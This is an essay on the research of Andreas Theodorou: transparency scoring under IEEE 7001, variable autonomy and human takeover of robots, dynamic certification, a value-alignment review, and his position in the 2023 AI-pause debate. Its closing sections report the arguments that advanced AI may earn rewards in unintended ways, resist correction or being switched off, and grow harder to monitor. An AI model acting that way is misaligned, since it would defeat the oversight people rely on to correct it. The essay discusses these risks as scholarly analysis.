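### Who paid for the work, and what he did

The Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, a private Swedish funder, funded RAIN. Most of Theodorou's other projects at Umeå had European funding, and his role in them varied considerably. The table is based on his CV and *Research Projects*, where he lists his roles.

| Project | Dates | Theodorou's role | Funder |
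|---|---|---|---|
| AI4EU | 2019–22 | Helped run interviews about the EU's assessment list and develop self-assessment tools | EU, Horizon 2020 |
| HumanE-AI-Net | 2021 | Co-investigator in a small project on people's mental models of AI and the stories they tell about it | EU, Horizon 2020 |
| Trustworthy AI | 2020–22 | Co-investigator for Umeå, developing teaching material | EU, Erasmus+ |
| ROXANNE | From 2019 | Member of the advisory ethics board | EU, Horizon 2020 |
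| RAIN | 2020–22 | Principal investigator | Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation |
| EXPLAIN | 2022–25 | Principal investigator for Umeå | Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency, under the international Eureka programme |

AI4EU set out to build a shared European platform for AI tools. Its "deep dive" interviews began in 2019, when the European Commission wanted to know how organisations coped with a draft checklist for trustworthy AI. The interviews gave Theodorou direct experience of the problem RAIN was meant to solve: Brännström and colleagues complained that such guidelines are too abstract for some systems and raise irrelevant issues for others. The Umeå group also wrote a shorter checklist, which Dignum, Nieves and colleagues published in 2021 as *An Abbreviated Assessment List*.

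HumanE-AI-Net, a network of European research centres and companies, funded the 2025 paper on contesting decisions through another of its small projects. ROXANNE developed technology for investigating organised crime. Theodorou advised it on ethics, and his CV lists no work on building its tools.

### Scoring transparency

Theodorou also helped to write a standard on transparency, the subject of his doctorate. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards, authorised the project in December 2016 under the number P7001. Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, chaired the working group. IEEE approved the standard in December 2021 and published it in March 2022 as IEEE 7001-2021. *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022) has 21 authors, including Theodorou and his former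 Bath colleague Rob Wortham.

His share of the drafting is hard to separate from the others', but his influence is visible. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), an account of the draft that he co-wrote, takes from his 2017 paper with Wortham and Bryson the idea that people should be able to ask about a system's status at a given moment or over a period. Under the standard, the information must also be honest, relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour and presented in a form that suits the person receiving it.

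That last condition led the working group to score transparency separately for five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has a scale from 0, for no transparency, to 5. Winfield and colleagues gave shortened versions of two of the scales as they apply to robots:

| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
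| 1 | A manual describing how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A timed log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that also includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions |
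| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The investigators' scale requires a robot to meet all the lower levels before it can reach a higher one, but the users' scale does not. The top two levels for investigators closely resemble the Bath group's trace and display for R5. R5 would probably still have reached only level 2, because its log used the group's own format.

To show how the scoring works, Winfield and colleagues assessed an imaginary teddy bear with cameras for eyes and a chatbot for conversation. It scored 2 for users because it came with a manual and an interactive guide, and 1 for the public because it said it was a robot when switched on. It also scored 2 for investigators, but only assuming its makers had added a data recorder after an earlier study of its risks.

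A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for at least one group. A robot with an adequate manual could therefore comply even if it kept no record of an accident. Winfield and colleagues acknowledged that claiming compliance without giving the scores would be misleading, and wanted makers to report all five. They advised choosing the level for each group according to how much harm the system could do.

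They also admitted that some of the higher levels required techniques that were not yet ready, especially for systems that learn. A chatbot can now easily answer "why did you just do that?", but a fluent answer may not reflect what caused the behaviour. Before awarding level 3, an assessor would have to confirm that it does, which remains difficult for a neural network.

The standard's tests check whether a feature is present, not how well people understand the system with that feature. This makes assessment manageable, but it leaves out the understanding Theodorou had measured at Bath, where the same display seemed to help some viewers far more than others.

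## Barcelona, industry and his views on advanced AI (2023 to 2026)

Theodorou left Umeå for the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya (UPC) in Barcelona, probably between the spring of 2023 and the summer of 2024. *From fear to action* (Baum, Bryson and colleagues, 2023), which he co-signed in May 2023, lists his affiliation as VeRAI, his company in Umeå. *Negotiating Control* (Bakirtzis, Chiou and Theodorou, 2024), from July 2024, lists it as UPC. *Variable autonomy for human-robot teaming* (Theodorou, Chiou and colleagues, 2024), an editorial from that November, gives his address as UPC's Department of Computer Science. That month he described himself as an "Assimilated Associate Professor" who was starting a robotics laboratory.

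At Bath he had made a robot's decisions visible, and at Umeå he had worked on checking and challenging decisions a machine had already made. At UPC he wrote mainly about how people can intervene while a machine is working and how much freedom it should have.

### When a person should take over

Theodorou had taken up the first of these questions in Sweden. *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021), which he co-wrote, argued that the presence of a human does not guarantee human control. AI guidelines often include "human oversight", which engineers tend to provide by giving the person one fixed position. Someone "in the loop" takes part in every decision, which slows the system down, and may know too little to decide well. A supervisor "on the loop" watches and steps in when necessary, but will intervene too rarely if they trust the machine too much, or too often if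 they trust it too little. Leaving the person out makes sense for emergency braking, where a driver would react too slowly. But people who hand over more and more of a task can lose the skill and awareness they need when the machine fails.

The group's alternative was variable autonomy, a design in which control can shift between a human and a machine during a task. Designers must decide in advance which of the machine's powers can change, who may change them and what should trigger the change. Methnani and colleagues considered this a moral advantage as well as a technical one, because an organisation must name the people responsible for each part of the system to make these decisions.

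They illustrated the idea with the Apple Card, a credit card whose limits were set by an algorithm supplied by Goldman Sachs. Some men received much higher limits than their wives, even when the wife had a better credit score. Customers who appealed were told that the algorithm had made the decision and that they could not challenge it. Under Apple's policy, they also had to wait six months before appealing. New York's financial regulator did not conclude that the companies had discriminated unlawfully, but it criticised the lack of transparency and the poor handling of appeals.

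Under variable autonomy, the algorithm would keep setting ordinary limits by itself, but a customer's complaint would transfer control to a representative whom the companies had chosen and trained beforehand. The representative would see the steps that led to the disputed limit in enough detail to explain or correct it. If the fault seemed likely to affect other customers, the representative would know which colleague could inspect the system.

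This is a sensible appeals procedure, but it stretches the idea of variable autonomy, since the algorithm has finished its task before anyone takes over. A wife who never learns her husband's limit will not complain, so no one will take over. The plan also assumes that the representative can get the reasons for a decision, which may be impossible if the algorithm is a black box.

Robots are a harder test because a handover may have to happen in seconds. Methnani and colleagues thought that the machine should sometimes be able to start the transfer, since a person might be overloaded, stressed or unresponsive. Rotterdam's fire department already uses robots to explore and extinguish fires that are too dangerous for firefighters, according to *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*. In that study, Verhagen and colleagues proposed a way to measure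 whether people keep real control as tasks pass back and forth. They recorded how people responded during and after simulated missions, then interviewed them about the reasons. The study goes further than the Apple Card example because it tests the idea on people who have to make the decisions. Theodorou included it in the collection that his 2024 editorial introduced.

A person must know what a robot is doing in order to take over at the right moment. Methnani, Chiou and colleagues, with Theodorou as the last of four authors, reviewed how the robotics literature on variable autonomy had dealt with this in *Who's in Charge Here?* (2024). As far as they could tell, most of that literature overlooked transparency and explanation or did not consider them explicitly. They suggested that designers start with the team's mission and then ask who needs information, what they need to know, why they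 need it and how to provide it. The answers would differ, for example, for a firefighter steering a robot through smoke and an engineer investigating a crash. Theodorou had also worked on a visual cue to help with switching between levels of autonomy, the subject of *Robot Health Indicator* (2023), which is listed among his publications on dblp (*Andreas Theodorou*).

Other research supports the emphasis on how a handover works. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of studies of human-AI teams, concludes that giving the machine more autonomy can help or harm. The outcome depends on how the team shares control, how smoothly it transfers responsibility and whether the human stays aware of what is happening.

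Large language models offer a new way to arrange handovers, since an operator can talk to the robot. Lakhnati and colleagues, whose work also appeared in Theodorou's collection, tried this in virtual reality. They found that a language model worked poorly as the sole controller, mainly because it responded unpredictably and depended on a slow cloud connection. *Intent-driven LLM ensemble planning for flexible multi-robot manipulation* describes a more cautious arrangement, in which an operator can change the robots' objectives mid-task in ordinary language, while a second language model and a conventional program check the plan.

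*Negotiating Control* was Theodorou's own attempt to combine learning with rules. The robot would have a fast controller that learns by trial and error from rewards, and a slower one that uses logic to check the robot's behaviour against written norms. A third component would settle conflicts between them and decide how much autonomy the robot should have at any moment. Whenever the human took over, the system would record what they did and use it to adjust the rewards. The robot could also treat situations that had repeatedly prompted a takeover as signs of danger or uncertainty.

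Bakirtzis and colleagues reported no experiment in this four-page paper, and their design has a problem they did not address. They noted that robot operators often have inaccurate mental models, which lead them to trust a machine too much or refuse to use it. If so, some takeovers will be mistakes, and a robot that learns from every takeover will learn from those too. An operator who panics whenever the robot enters a narrow corridor could teach it to avoid corridors.

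### Extending a robot's permissions step by step

Variable autonomy concerns control during a task, but regulators must also decide which tasks a machine may attempt. They usually test a product once and then approve it. *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella et al., 2024), which Theodorou co-wrote, argued that a single test does not suit machines that keep learning, or that work well in one place and badly in another. It proposed dynamic certification, in which a machine starts with narrow permissions and gains wider ones as evidence of its safety accumulates. Bakirtzis had introduced the method in 2023 with other colleagues, including David Danks and Ufuk Topcu, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper. The later paper connected the method with the legal, ethical and social requirements that Theodorou and Aler Tubella had studied in Umeå.

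For example, a regulator might first allow a drone to fly over the countryside in daylight. If it flew safely there, the regulator could let it fly at night or over more populated areas. The regulator could also withdraw permissions if the drone's performance got worse or a new danger was discovered. Similarly, regulators usually approve a new drug for a narrow use and extend the approval as they learn more.

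The paper's longer example is a city delivery robot. Its designers begin with a formal model, which is a precise description of the robot and how it should behave. This exposes conflicts early, such as the one between delivering on time and moving slowly through crowds. They then test the robot in a realistic simulation, and next in a controlled place, such as a purpose-built street, where they set up situations in which it is likely to fail. Finally, they release it into the city, watch it closely and use what they learn to revise the model. Bakirtzis and colleagues put testing before deployment because they thought "deploy and monitor" would lead to repeated accidents.

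Dynamic certification makes an important improvement on a glass box because it allows for the right requirements to differ between a village and a city centre, and to change as people learn more. By contrast, the bank in the Umeå group's example could write down its norms and apply them everywhere.

It is less clear how much evidence a regulator should require before giving a machine its next permission. Bakirtzis and colleagues called for clear thresholds but did not propose any, and a thousand safe flights over fields may reveal little about the safety of flying over a school. The regulator grants new permissions based on past behaviour, but if a robot has since changed through learning, some of that evidence comes from an earlier version of it. The paper treats such change as desirable, so its method would need a rule for deciding when an update is large enough to require new tests.

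The five authors acknowledged that simulations need better models of how pedestrians behave and that regulators need standards precise enough to apply. They warned that without such advances, dynamic certification could become a checklist that repeats the failures of existing regulation. Their paper is best read as a research plan, since it does not report the certification of any actual machine.

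### What value alignment means

In March 2026, Theodorou and three researchers at Bath published *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026). Value alignment means getting AI systems to act in accordance with human values, but researchers disagree about its exact meaning, so they reviewed the literature to find a clearer definition.

A search of Scopus, a database of academic publications, returned 734 papers. The team chose 128 of them and added 44 from their bibliographies, making 172. One person then labelled passages in the abstracts, introductions and conclusions according to what they discussed, and did the same for the full text of 85 papers. The team grouped the labels into six themes:

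| Theme | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Drivers and approaches | Why researchers worry about alignment, and which disciplines they use |
| Challenges | The difficulty of expressing priorities and applying ethical theories |
| Values | How values vary with context, change over time and differ between groups |
| Cognitive processes in humans and AI | How people and machines learn values and use them in decisions |
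| Human-agent teaming | How people and machines share information and understand each other |
| Design and development | Whose needs a system should meet, and how to test whether it does |

McKinlay and colleagues found that researchers often used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably, and suggested distinguishing between them. Values, such as safety, are general and abstract. In a self-driving car, safety might produce the goal of keeping a certain distance from cyclists, and a passenger might prefer arriving late to passing too close. A car that meets the goal perfectly could still be unsafe if its designers chose the wrong distance. The Umeå group had met the same problem when it tried to turn fairness into a rule about mortgages.

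The review defines alignment as "an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents" in which people try to express abstract values and put them into practice in different settings. They have to allow for the limited abilities of both humans and machines, and for groups whose values conflict. This definition is more practical than treating alignment as something a developer finishes before release, because people's values and circumstances change afterwards. But it offers no test of whether a particular system is aligned today, which someone deciding whether to release it needs to know.

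The themes describe the field reasonably well as it stood in 2023, with some large gaps. The search ended in November of that year, more than two years before the review appeared, so the review misses research done while language models became far more capable. The search covered only English-language papers that Scopus classed as computer science. One person did the labelling, so there is no way to tell whether a second reader would have found the same six themes.

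These choices also affect one of the main findings, that researchers had paid more attention to the technical problem of making a system follow values than to which values it should follow. McKinlay and colleagues may well be right, but they searched only computer science, so they will have missed much work by philosophers, and they favoured papers on implementation when choosing the 85 for full analysis.

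### A textbook and a move to industry

Theodorou also co-wrote *Trustworthy AI* (Dignum, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2026), a Cambridge University Press textbook. The other two authors are Juan Carlos Nieves of Umeå and Marçal Mora-Cantallops of the University of Alcalá, who coordinated the Erasmus+ project on the same subject. The bookseller Adlibris (2026) lists the book at 154 pages, with a publication date of 30 September 2026. The book grew out of an educational framework, presumably the one from the Erasmus+ project.

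The book's intended readers include students of law, business and policy as well as computing. It introduces transparency, fairness, accountability, human oversight and the involvement of the people a system affects, using realistic scenarios and questions for reflection. It aims to develop readers' ethical reasoning rather than teach them to follow rules. This complements Theodorou's work on turning values into rules that a computer can check, since someone still has to judge whether those rules are right.

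The book's author biography, reproduced by the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln, lists UPC among the posts Theodorou held "prior to his move to industry". It does not give his industry employer or the date of the move. The value-alignment review lists an institution for each of his three co-authors but none for him, so he may have left UPC by March 2026.

### Governance instead of a pause

Theodorou had been sceptical of fears about all-powerful machines since at least 2019, when he criticised popular stories about them in his thesis. The debate became much more urgent in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and the Future of Life Institute then published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of more powerful models for six months. Its signatories included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

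Thirteen people, including Theodorou, Bryson and Dignum, wrote *From fear to action*, a reply published on 18 May 2023. They declared that they had contributed equally, so the article shows what Theodorou was willing to endorse, though the wording may not be his. Their central claim was that the world needed "not a pause in development, but governance".

Baum and colleagues pointed out that existing models would keep affecting jobs, spreading disinformation and using energy even if nobody trained a larger one, and that a limit based on GPT-4 would not cover less powerful systems that could do harm. They accepted that society should discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human abilities, as long as the discussion relied on facts. But they thought speculation about losing control of civilisation distracted from present harms and made the technology's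 course seem inevitable. In their view, the biggest risk came from "relatively weak AI systems" that people developed or used irresponsibly.

They wanted governments to enforce accountability throughout a system's life, independent experts to oversee safety, and researchers to have access to the models. They also worried that a few private companies would gain too much power. These proposals follow naturally from Theodorou's work on audits and standards. The point about existing models is a good reason not to rely on a pause alone, but a weaker reason to reject one, because a government can regulate current systems while delaying more powerful ones. The open letter had also asked for safety rules that outside experts would audit.

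The article also describes AI systems as products, which nobody can really "negotiate with, trust or love". Fourteen months later, Theodorou co-wrote a paper about robots and people negotiating control. The contradiction is mostly one of wording, because "negotiation" in the paper means a software procedure. Still, few other products can start a transfer of control when their operator fails to respond, and calling such a machine a product does little to establish how safe it is.

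The opposing view is that advanced AI is dangerous in its own right, because greater ability makes a system harder to control even when its makers are careful. The 2026 review that Theodorou co-wrote sets out much of this argument. A more capable machine, acting in more kinds of situation, can do more damage and is harder to test in advance. It may earn its reward in a way its designers never intended. It might also resist correction. Soares and colleagues argued in 2015 that a sufficiently intelligent agent could try to stop people from switching it off, because it could not achieve its goal once off. Such an agent would not need to be conscious or hostile.

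This possibility is awkward for the review's own definition of alignment, since ongoing correction works only if the machine keeps accepting it. McKinlay and colleagues did not think that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, represented most of the alignment problem. But they reported, with apparent approval, another group's argument that researchers can work on near-term and long-term risks at once. That position is more accommodating than the 2023 article's, but both works had several authors, so the difference does not establish that Theodorou changed his mind.

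More recent evidence strengthens the opposing view. In its December 2026 report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the British AI Security Institute found that models become harder to monitor as their abilities grow, even when no one uses them carelessly. The findings weaken the claim that the main danger is weak systems in irresponsible hands, though they do not show that a system is about to escape human control. They also affect Theodorou's proposals, because a person who cannot tell what a machine is doing will not know when to take over.

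His demand for governance is more convincing than the article's ranking of risks. Governments would need independent auditors and enforceable rules whether they feared biased lending or a machine that resisted shutdown. Dynamic certification resembles a selective pause, since a regulator would refuse a system new permissions until there was evidence that it could use them safely. However, it would not have satisfied everyone who signed the open letter to stop laboratories from training more powerful machines, because it restricts only where a machine may operate.
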